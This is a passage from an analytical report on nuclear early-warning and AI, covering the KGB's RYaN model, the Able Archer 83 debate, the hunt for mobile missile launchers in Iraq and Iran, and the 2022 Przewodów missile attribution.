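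The model fixed the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, have a desirable margin at 70 and be dangerously inferior below 40. Reports went to the Politburo once a month. The experts at first expected the Soviet score to rise as the country's technology improved, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

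The formula is not public. A simple version would multiply each country's result on every element by the weight of that element, add up the results, and compare the totals:

score = 100 × (Soviet total) / (American total)

Suppose the Soviet total is 54 and the American total is 90, which gives a score of 60. If the American total then rises to 120 while the Soviet total stays at 54, the score falls to 45, whether Washington is planning an attack or only trying to deter one.

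The model therefore measured strength. KGB analysts supplied the prediction of an attack by assuming, before the model was switched on, that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. In Chernavskikh and Palayer's terms, they used a descriptive system as a predictive one.

The review's figures are consistent with each other, but they are second-hand, and the board often qualified them with "reportedly". The most alarming claim in the review is that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below the threshold of 40. That claim should probably not carry much weight, because the board also found that the model was apparently not tied to military plans. It had no evidence that the Politburo ever drew up plans based on the scores, and it called the model's influence on the Politburo "not clear".

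The timing also suggests that the score did not drive policy. The Soviet Union did not attack when the score was 45, far below the supposedly safe level of 60. Fear of an American strike began to fade in 1984, when the score was near the danger line and Soviet leaders relying on the model should have been most afraid.

The number may still have impressed Soviet leaders. The board noted that almost all of the top leaders had trained as engineers and might have trusted something that looked scientific. The weakness the number measured was also partly real. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required.

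### Blood banks and parking lots

In the spring of 1981 (the board gives both March and May) Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of KGB officers that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a special institute until November to write instructions for collecting evidence, and some officers thought the instructions were poor because they were rushed. On 17 February 1983, according to a CIA study, cables marked "eyes only" ordered the heads of KGB posts to organize a permanent watch with their entire operational staff. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never before required.

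Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), describes four kinds of indicator, using the files of the Stasi, the East German security service:

- Political and military signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials all leaving a dinner at once, and faster maintenance of missiles.
- Intelligence signs included more Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries and embassies destroying documents.
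- Civil defence signs included large blood drives, checks on fallout shelters and museums moving their collections.
- Economic signs included transfers of assets to banks in neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock.

The KGB also wanted to know about movements of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings, according to the board.

Nearly all of these signs have innocent explanations. Hospitals run blood drives every year, and museums close for repairs. A list like this is useful only if someone knows how often each sign appears when nobody is planning a war.

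Warsaw Pact services argued for years about what to include in the list of warning signs. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained in 1983 that it was too narrow. Miles dates the final version, with 292 indicators, to 1986. These indicators seem to have been separate from the 40,000 elements in the power score. That may explain why the board described a model already producing monthly reports, while Miles describes an unfinished research project. The score may have been running while engineers were still working out how a computer could combine the warning signs. It is doubtful that any computer ever did so reliably.

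### How asking for signs produced them

The board thought the collection effort had become a "self-reinforcing cycle". Leaders in Moscow worried about an attack and ordered officers abroad to look for signs of one. The officers sent whatever fitted the order, often without context or a source. Headquarters took these as confirmation, became more worried and asked for more reports.

In March 1984 the chief of the KGB's London post told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The story came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The post also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters singled out that report as especially interesting. The officers who wrote these reports did not believe an attack was coming. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and some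 thought the post's own alarming reports were partly to blame for the mistake.

Reports like these can mislead. Suppose analysts in Moscow think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that NATO is preparing an attack, and ten separate reports arrive. If such reports are twice as common before an attack as in peacetime, each one doubles the odds, and after ten the chance is about 50 per cent. But if officers send reports because headquarters demands them, the reports are equally common in peacetime, so they are not evidence of an attack and the chance is still 1 in 1,000. An analyst who overlooks the effect of the order will wrongly put it at about 50 per cent.

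The importance of this loop is easy to overstate. The London post often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it. Much of the evidence probably comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. The clearest examples date from four months after the exercise that supposedly brought the world close to war.

The loop also ended without a war. By mid-1984 the KGB was still asking for reports, but less urgently, and American technology was becoming a higher priority. The board suggested that Soviet leaders reconsidered partly because the attack they had expected for more than two years had not come. In January 1985 an officer visiting from London raised the programme with a senior friend at headquarters, who dismissed it with "a strong Russian expletive". The KGB kept RYaN going until late 1991.

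Frightened leaders, obedient officers and cables would have been enough to sustain the loop without a computer, and the KGB would have left sources out of its field reports either way. Automation may have made things worse by creating a demand for large amounts of data and making the result seem precise. The fear had other causes, including the new American missiles and the memory of Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

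### The dispute over Able Archer 83

The debate over how dangerous this was centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise on 7–11 November 1983 in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version tested new procedures and simulated moving forces through several levels of alert.

The board thought the Soviet reaction was unparalleled in scale. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November the KGB ordered its posts in Western Europe to look for signs of an attack. The board had "little doubt"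 that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found it hard to gauge how worried they were and noted that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

This reversed the view of American intelligence agencies, which had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent conflict. Other researchers have also taken the fear seriously. Fischer (1997), a CIA historian, thought genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. In 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only making propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, thinks the answer was "both".

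Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth that grew from Gordievsky's account and reliance on American sources. East German officers knew the exercise's scenario in advance and wrote that it did not reflect how NATO saw the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been most likely.

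His best evidence on RYaN itself is a remark by Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, who told the Stasi about a month before Able Archer that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Several intelligence chiefs also distrusted the project. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spying, called it a "burdensome waste of time".

Miles's case has gaps as well. The KGB's archives remain closed, so the absence of a document proves little, and former Soviet generals had reasons to deny that they had panicked. The Politburo's silence is also weak evidence about the commanders who moved the weapons. Accounts differ even on basic dates. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a letter first published in the journal *Survival*, corrects the historian Gordon Barrass, who wrote that the exercise started on 2 November.

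The two sides agree that tension was high and that some Soviet air units raised their readiness. They disagree mainly about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. Miles argues more convincingly that a computer program did not nearly start a war in November 1983, because there is little sign that anyone in Moscow trusted the program enough for that to happen. But the board has fairly good evidence that the reporting was bad, and that finding does not depend on war having been close.

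Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. That decision may have mattered more than anything the programme did. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". In the flash-war model, this counts as an American response of zero, which gave the Soviet side nothing to respond to.

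### A person who doubted the machine

Six weeks before the exercise, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a group of missiles. The system was about a year old and gave at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly decided that the alarm was false. Accounts differ on what he did next. The Conversation reports that he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, while Miles writes that the General Staff accepted his conclusion straight away. If Miles is correct, the staff probably did not expect an attack, since frightened officers would probably have challenged Petrov. It is still uncomfortable that so much depended on one man's judgment, because another officer in his place might have believed the alarm.

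### Nothing to learn from

Experts chose RYaN's weights by hand. Machine learning would instead adjust them by comparing past data with what happened next, which works well when there are many examples of what it has to predict. Engineers can check a missile-tracking program against hundreds of test flights. Nobody has a comparable record of enemy intentions, which helps explain why Chernavskikh and Palayer distrust predictions of them. In their 2025 paper, they judge what such systems might do and do not report how a warning model has performed in a crisis.

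No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so a warning program has no examples of such an attack to learn from. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day so far, but it would be useless for warning.

Even a very good program would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of real preparations and gives a false alarm on only one quiet day in 1,000, and that an attack is in preparation on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 10,000 days the program will give about ten false alarms and one true one, so an alarm has roughly a 9 per cent chance of being real. A careful officer should doubt it, but may not feel able to with only eight minutes to decide.

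This example also generously assumes numbers that nobody could measure. Testing the 99 per cent figure would take real attacks. The underlying risk of attack is uncertain too. If it has been constant since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, then 77 years without an attack are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any yearly risk from zero to about 4 per cent.

Designers can use substitutes for data on nuclear attacks, but each has a drawback. RYaN's designers relied on the Second World War, which was fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons. Designers could also teach a program what ordinary days look like and have it flag anything unusual. Peacetime data is plentiful enough to make this feasible, but unusual activity is not necessarily hostile. The Able Archer 83 exercise would have stood out because its procedures were new.

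Military exercises are the closest thing to examples of an attack, but they are the hardest to use. A program that learned to treat them as attacks would raise an alarm every autumn, while one that learned to ignore them would miss an attack that used an exercise as cover. The Soviets had reason to fear such an attack, having used exercises in 1968 to bring troops into Czechoslovakia before crushing the reform movement there. An enemy who knew which signs the program tracked could also avoid them, for instance by not building up its blood supplies.

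## Fix and track: the hunt for mobile missile launchers

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive one, so a government has to worry about how well an enemy can find its weapons. Missile silos and airfields stay where they are, and an enemy can learn their coordinates in peacetime. But an attacker has to fix and track every missile-carrying submarine and truck at the same time, because they move.

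The size of the force matters as much as the attacker's skill. Suppose a government thinks that three surviving launchers are enough to deter an attack, and that each launcher has the same chance *s* of surviving, whatever happens to the others. The chance that exactly *k* out of *n* launchers survive is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* launchers out of *n*. Adding up the cases with three or more survivors gives the table below.

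| Launchers | Attacker destroys each with 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 7% | under 1% |
| 20 | over 99% | 32% | under 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 8% |

An attacker whose chance of finding each launcher rises from 50 to 90 per cent ruins a force of ten but barely affects a force of 100. This calculation favours the owner because it assumes that the attacker finds each launcher independently, whereas an attacker who broke the owner's radio codes might find them all at once.

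Better tracking can raise the risk of escalation before anyone fires. Say the government with 20 launchers hears that its rival's new drones and software have raised the figure from 50 to 90 per cent. If so, its chance of keeping a deterrent after an attack has fallen from near certainty to about one in three. It may be wrong about the software, but it cannot check. In peacetime it might build more launchers or keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. In a crisis it might conclude that it has to fire its missiles before they are destroyed, which analysts call the "use-or-lose" problem.

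### How far a launcher can drive

A launcher that can drive in any direction is somewhere inside a circle around the place where an operator last saw it. The area of the circle is π × (speed × time since the sighting)². At 40 km/h, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago may be up to 20 km away, anywhere in about 1,260 square kilometres. After five minutes it may be up to 3.3 km away, and the area is about 35 square kilometres, one thirty-sixth as large.

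The Pentagon made the same calculation after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi Scud launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, so a pilot might have to search 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres).

Whether an attacker can destroy a launcher somewhere in such an area depends on the weapon. Suppose a nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km, an area of 28 square kilometres. The attacker then needs at least 45 warheads for a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago, but only two for one last seen five minutes ago. Against 100 launchers, that is 4,500 warheads compared with 200. Faster tracking could therefore turn a hopeless attack into one that a large nuclear power could at least consider. With conventional bombs that wreck a launcher within 50 metres, the attacker would need more than 4,000 to cover even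 the five-minute area, so it has to keep the launcher in view until the bomb lands.

Real launchers are heavy vehicles that mostly stay on roads. On a single road without junctions, the launcher is somewhere on a 40 km stretch after 30 minutes and on a stretch of less than 7 km after five. That is much less to search than the whole circle, but a shorter delay also helps less, because it cuts the distance only six-fold. Hiding places make the search harder. If the crew reaches a tunnel after three minutes, a five-minute-old sighting is no more useful than a half-hour-old one.

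Submarines have far more room to move than mobile launchers. A submarine travelling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of sea a day after its pursuers lose it. The best chance of finding it again is usually at a narrow passage it has to use, where sensors can pick it up and give its pursuers a new known position to search from.

### Scuds in 1991

In the Gulf War the Americans often knew where a launcher had just been, because satellites detected each launch. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, Iraq had up to 50 Soviet-made mobile launchers and dozens of its own. Allied aircraft patrolled areas called "Scud boxes" in the hope of catching crews in the open, but crews could come out, fire and hide again within minutes. British and American special forces also searched western Iraq on foot and by vehicle. *Special Operations Forces and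 Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study, found that the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures made the search extremely difficult.

Coalition aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. The US Air Force's own survey of the war later concluded that most, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds, according to GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, a US Defense Department account. Commanders had announced 16 destroyed, but Iraq said it had lost none, and Time reported that a Pentagon spokesman conceded the damage was less than his department first thought. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any.

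The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq launched about five Scuds a day in the first ten days of the war and about one a day in the remaining 33. GulfLINK (1996) attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt. That is plausible, since crews that had to hide could not fire as often, but nobody knows how many missiles Iraq would have fired if the allies had left the launchers alone, and Iraq may have been saving some. The hunt did not prevent the worst attack, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, three days before the war ended.

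The main failure in 1991 was at the fix step, where pilots often picked the wrong targets. Image-recognition software could in principle do better than a pilot looking down at night from several kilometres up, though Iraq's decoys would be a problem for software too.

### Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's launchers as well as its missiles, because a missile without a launcher is of no immediate use. After a 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran had restored its missile arsenal by the time the next war began on 28 February 2026, according to Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official cited in *The Intelligence Assessment That Contradicts the Claims of "Destruction"* (Ben Ari, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site ynet.

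Less than two weeks into the new war, Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that strikes had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's ballistic missile launchers (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). Two Western estimates put the share at 60 per cent, unchanged from a week earlier despite constant bombing (Bloomberg, 2026, *Iran's Missile Launcher Arsenal Holds Steady Despite Strikes*). Israel thought that Iran had started with about 470 launchers (*US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*).

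By early April, US intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials said only 20 to 25 per cent could still operate. In the CNN report *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues trace much of the gap to definitions. Israel left out launchers that strikes had buried or trapped in tunnels, while the American figure may have included them. If both started from 470, the American count would be about 235 and the Israeli count about 95 to 120, a difference of 115 to 140 launchers. Much of that difference may depend on whether a truck behind a collapsed tunnel entrance counts as destroyed.

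The difference mattered once a ceasefire began on 8 April and Iranian crews could start digging. In early May, American intelligence assessed that Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, including 30 of 33 along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran 'retains significant missile capacity' contrary to Trump claims* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, citing US intelligence, reported that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. If the April figure of half already included buried launchers, digging cannot fully explain the rise to three-quarters. Iran may have repaired damaged launchers, or American analysts may have revised their estimate.

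Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told senators that the press reports were "not accurate" but gave no figure of his own. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) put the loss at roughly half the launchers and a third to half of the missiles. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours further strikes, so it had little reason to understate the damage.

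The missile counts are no more certain. Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* that in late March the United States was certain it had destroyed only about a third of the missiles, and that another third were probably damaged or buried. In April the White House claimed that the arsenal had been "razed". By November, US intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026).

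The size of the arsenal before the war is also uncertain. One Western estimate in November was that Iran still had at least 1,700 missiles after firing more than 2,200, and was building about 50 a month. If it had built missiles at that rate throughout the war, it must have started with about 3,500, even if the strikes destroyed none. The usual pre-war figure of 2,500 is lower partly because Israel counts only missiles that can reach Israel. A claim that a third of the arsenal is gone means little without an agreed total.

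The officials who supplied these figures were mostly anonymous and worked for governments fighting the war. The Iraqi example suggests treating their claims with caution. Pilots there reported destroying about 100 launchers, but the true number may have been zero, and much of the evidence for the lower count came from inspectors who could visit the country afterwards.

The United States used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, in the wider campaign, but it is hard to say how much software contributed because the public estimates do not separate the launchers it helped to find from the rest. Britzky and colleagues and Bloomberg attribute the difficulty to tunnels, to crews that fired and moved, and to air defences that still made parts of the country dangerous for aircraft. Software can shorten the time between a drone filming a launcher and an analyst recognizing it, but it does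 not help find a launcher under a mountain, and it needs a drone that can stay overhead.

### Did crews fire sooner?

Iran's launch figures suggest that its crews did not hurry to fire before they lost their launchers, as they should have done if the use-or-lose argument applied to ordinary missiles. By 19 March, according to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Iran's missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent since the start of the war. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Bloomberg that Iran was quite possibly preserving its launchers by slowing down and relying more on drones. FDD also thought Iran was conserving missiles, especially in its attacks on the Gulf states.

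Iran may have fired heavily in the first days to use its launchers before it lost them, or because it was carrying out a retaliation plan drawn up long before. Launcher losses would have reduced the rate of fire even if every surviving crew was firing as fast as it could. But only about 60 per cent of launchers were gone in mid-March, so losses alone probably do not explain a fall of 80 to 90 per cent.

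Pressure probably affected launcher crews differently from their commanders. A crew that has just left a tunnel and fears a drone overhead has good reason to fire quickly and drive back, while its commanders have reason to send it out less often.

This is limited evidence about nuclear war. The use-or-lose argument concerns a government that fears losing everything in one attack. Iran could lose a few launchers a day and keep the rest underground, so waiting made sense. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and its remaining missiles were more useful as a threat than as a last salvo.

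### How better tracking could push governments to fire first

Horowitz describes how a nuclear power might come to fear such an attack. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine data from many sensors fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could give warning whenever a missile submarine passed. Governments that lost confidence in their ability to retaliate might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI add that the side with better tracking may also become bolder and attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons, perhaps expecting the other side to hold back.

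The temptation to fire first can be put into a rough formula. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy really is about to strike, and *d* the share of the damage that a government would avoid by striking first. If being struck first costs 1, then waiting costs *q* on average, while firing first costs 1 − *d* for certain. On this reckoning, firing first looks better only if

*q* > 1 − *d*

A government that would avoid a tenth of the damage by striking first would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming, and one that would avoid half would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. Better tracking raises *d* for the side that has it, because it can destroy more of the other side's missiles before they fly. For the other side it mainly raises *q*, because that side knows its enemy now has more to gain from an attack. Each side's worry then increases the other's. The formula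 assumes that leaders act on calculation alone and leaves out revenge, so it is useful mainly for showing that vulnerability is not enough to justify a first strike unless a government also believes that an attack is near.

Horowitz also worries that fear of losing a fast conventional war could lead to pre-delegation, a risk that does not depend on tracking nuclear weapons. The same fear, or fear of an attack that kills the country's leaders, could also lead a government to adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. Horowitz describes an extreme example, a late Soviet system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, though researchers disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

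Countries differ in how exposed they are to this danger. Russia and the United States keep missiles that they can launch within minutes. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that France, which has no launch-on-warning posture, and China and India, which usually store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, run less risk of a hasty mistake because they would take longer to fire. But separate storage makes sense only if a government trusts its launchers to survive until the warheads reach them. Better tracking could therefore push the more relaxed countries towards keeping missiles ready to launch, which is more dangerous. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi, an Indian nuclear analyst, describes a similar risk that countries will adopt riskier postures to avoid having their forces neutralized. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China is probably building up its nuclear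 forces partly because it is concerned about advanced American conventional weapons. Building more launchers is expensive, but judging by the table of survivors, it may be the safer response.

### Why the pressure may be weaker than it looks

Horowitz does not think AI will necessarily have these effects. His framework combines confidence in the technology with confidence in a country's own second strike.

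He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. Automation bias is the main risk in the first period, but distrust carries risks too. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Leaders are worse off if they ignore a sound program that could show them a warning is false.

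A country that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from accepting the risks of a fast but unreliable system, so it can leave nuclear decisions to people. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation because they see their arsenals as vulnerable. On this view, the danger is greatest when a government that fears for its survival also trusts its software too much.

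Russia doesn't fit this framework neatly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, which should make it confident in its second strike, but it has also announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that other factors matter besides confidence in a second strike. He presents the link as a question that the coming years will answer.

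The attacker can also be overconfident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported new intelligence assessments that President Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage American forces could do to Iranian missile sites. Nothing suggests that software caused that mistake. A leader who made the same mistake before attacking another country's nuclear launchers would face retaliation from the ones that survived.

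The practical obstacles to a disarming strike are large. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a big country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the enemy was trying to hide them. In Iran, after more than a month of bombing by two of the world's most capable air forces, a fifth to a quarter of the launchers could still operate, by Israel's own count. A disarming nuclear strike would have to do much better in perhaps half an hour. The comparison is inexact because nuclear weapons have far larger blasts, but it suggests that software alone will not make up the difference.

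Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could reliably follow submarines, because small craft have limited power and underwater communication is difficult. Covering even the known passages would take a great many sensors and better batteries.

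Methods of hiding launchers also improve. Iran dug its tunnels over decades for this kind of war, and reopened blocked entrances after the bombing. A launcher's owner can use software too, perhaps to plan routes around satellite passes, and a decoy costs much less than a missile. Faster detection can also give the defender more time to check a warning, as it might have for Soviet leaders if RYaN had worked.

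### Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers

In June 2025, Ukraine used drones to attack bases for Russia's nuclear-capable strategic bombers in an operation known as Spider's Web. Ukraine had struck such targets before, and Chernavskikh and Palayer list attacks on bomber bases and an early-warning radar among the uses of its AI-enabled drones. Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but it did not use them in response to Spider's Web.

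This tests part of the argument, because Ukraine attacked forces that Russia counts on for nuclear deterrence. An attack on such forces does not automatically lead to nuclear use, even when the attacked country's published doctrine seems to allow it.

It is a much weaker test of the use-or-lose argument. The bombers were parked at known airfields, so Ukraine did not need to track hidden targets. Russia still had its silos, mobile missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia had also used its strategic bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to attack them and let Moscow interpret the strikes as part of the existing war. In the formula, *q* was close to zero. A harder test would be a similar attack by one nuclear-armed state on another that had a few dozen launchers and no submarines.

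## Attribution: Przewodów in 2022 and India and Pakistan in 2025

The pilots who hunted Iraqi and Iranian launchers knew whose launchers they were looking for, but governments don't always know at first who is behind an attack. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów, and the first reports wrongly blamed Russia. No fighting followed. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan within a day. The accusation, which Pakistan still rejects, led to four days of fighting between the two nuclear powers.

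### What "attribution" includes

Attribution involves three tasks, and completing one does not complete the next. Analysts trace a weapon's path back to its launch point, identify who fired it, and judge whether anyone in authority ordered the attack.

In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile accidentally flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from inside India, where only India could have launched it. Pakistan therefore knew almost at once who had launched the missile, but it depended largely on India's word for whether the launch was intentional. Two days later India said that a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused the launch, and it later dismissed three officers.

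| Task | Typical evidence | What software can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the path | Radar tracks, satellite detection of a launch, the shape of a crater | Nearly all of it, if a sensor was watching |
| Identifying who fired | Debris, maps of who holds the launch point, cartridges, phone records | Matching and searching, but not collecting the evidence |
| Judging whether it was ordered | Intercepted orders, informers, past behaviour, the accused government's account | Sorting and translating, but little of the judgment |

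Computers have traced missile paths for decades, but a program that judged whether someone had ordered a strike would face the same shortage of examples that RYaN did.

### The night of 15 November

The Ukrainian air force counted about 90 Russian cruise missiles fired at Ukraine that day, and Ukraine claimed to have intercepted 73. At 15:40 (all times are Polish), a missile hit Przewodów, about 7.5 km inside Poland. Bertrand, Liptak and colleagues report in *Inside the US scramble to run down the facts* that Polish officials began hearing of an explosion at about 16:00. The news began reaching allies and the public around 19:00.

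Shortly before 20:00 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Its only source was an unnamed "senior U.S. intelligence official", according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Leaked messages described by Fox News (2022) show that the agency sent the news alert less than ten minutes after its reporter passed on the tip. One editor asked whether the alert needed a second source, and another approved it because she thought a senior colleague had vetted the official. The colleague had approved the same source in the past but knew nothing about this tip.

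At about the same time, a Pentagon spokesman told reporters that he had no information to corroborate the story. Some of his colleagues had only just heard of the blast from the media. About an hour after the news broke, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russian missiles had hit Poland and called it "a very significant escalation". Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, quickly called Zelensky's office to urge more care. At 22:35 Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, dismissed the idea of a stray Ukrainian missile as a Russian "conspiracy theory", as Responsible Statecraft (2022) records.

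Poland raised the readiness of some military units, and President Andrzej Duda discussed Article 4 of the NATO treaty with Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg. Article 4 lets a member that feels threatened call for consultations, while Article 5 commits the allies to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Accounts differ on whether Poland made a formal request. EA WorldView (2022) reported that it had invoked Article 4, while DW's *Biden says 'unlikely' missile fired from Russia* (2022) reported that it had not by Wednesday morning. NATO's ambassadors met that day.

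That evening the Polish foreign ministry announced that a "Russia-made missile" had killed two Polish citizens, and it summoned the Russian ambassador (Polish MFA, 2022). The wording was careful, because Russia and Ukraine both used missiles of Soviet or Russian design. Ukrainska Pravda (2022) nevertheless ran the headline "Poland confirms missile is Russian", and others made the same mistake.

President Biden was at a summit in Bali when aides woke him in the middle of the night. Subramanian (2022) logged his movements in *Pool Reports of November 16, 2022*. His call with Duda ended at 22:30 Polish time and his call with Stoltenberg at 23:13. At about 02:00 he met other leaders and told them, according to *How the Biden White House scrambled after Poland missile blast*, a Reuters account in The Business Standard, that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had caused the blast. At 02:53 he came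 out to speak to reporters and said it was "unlikely", given the trajectory, that the missile had come from Russia (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the Explosion and Loss of Life*, 2022).

That was more than 11 hours after the explosion and nearly seven after the AP alert. The next afternoon Stoltenberg said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the explosion, that nothing indicated a deliberate attack, and that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because of its war. Zelensky said on Wednesday that he had "no doubt" the missile was not Ukrainian, then said on Thursday that he did not know what had happened. In September 2023 Polish prosecutors concluded that a Ukrainian interceptor had gone out of control.

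### Why the answer was Ukraine

A NATO aircraft already flying over Poland tracked the missile's trajectory, and NATO and Poland received the radar data, according to the Kyiv Independent, citing CNN. The NATO official who disclosed this did not say who had launched the missile. American officials also examined satellite data. As far as anyone has reported, the sensors recorded the missile automatically and people interpreted the data.

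By the evening of the explosion, volunteers who study photographs of weapons had recognized part of the engine of a 5V55, an interceptor for the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, in the wreckage. President Macron's office in France warned that the type of missile would not necessarily show who was responsible, since many countries have the same weapons. Cazalet (2022), in *Assessing the Causes of the Przewodów Incident*, agreed that the place of manufacture proved little, because factories in both Russia and Ukraine had made the 5V55. But he estimated the nearest Russian S-300 units were more than 800 km away. A stray Syrian interceptor that reached Cyprus in 2019 had flown a little over 220 km. If the wreckage was a 5V55, Ukraine had almost certainly fired it.

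This example uses invented numbers to show why identifying the missile as a 5V55 was much more informative than calling it "Russian-made". An analyst who knows only that Russia is bombarding western Ukraine might put the chance that Russia fired the missile at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Learning that it was Russian-made should hardly change those odds, because nearly every missile in the air that day was. Suppose the chance of finding 5V55 debris is 1 in 100 if Russia fired and 9 in 10 if Ukraine did. Finding that debris changes the odds to 4 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.9, and the chance that Russia fired the missile falls to about 4 per cent.

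The interceptor's path was also consistent with an accident. Cazalet explains that an interceptor aims at a point ahead of its target. If a Russian cruise missile was flying west past the Ukrainian battery, the interceptor would have headed towards Poland. The hills around Lviv could then have blocked the battery's radar, and the interceptor would have flown on until it ran out of speed. Soviet designers often left out the timer that destroys a stray interceptor, because crews might also want to fire at targets on the ground. *Sitrep for November 15–16 (as of 15:00)* (2022), by the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of open-source investigators, suggested that the Russian missile was heading for the Dobrotvir power station near Lviv.

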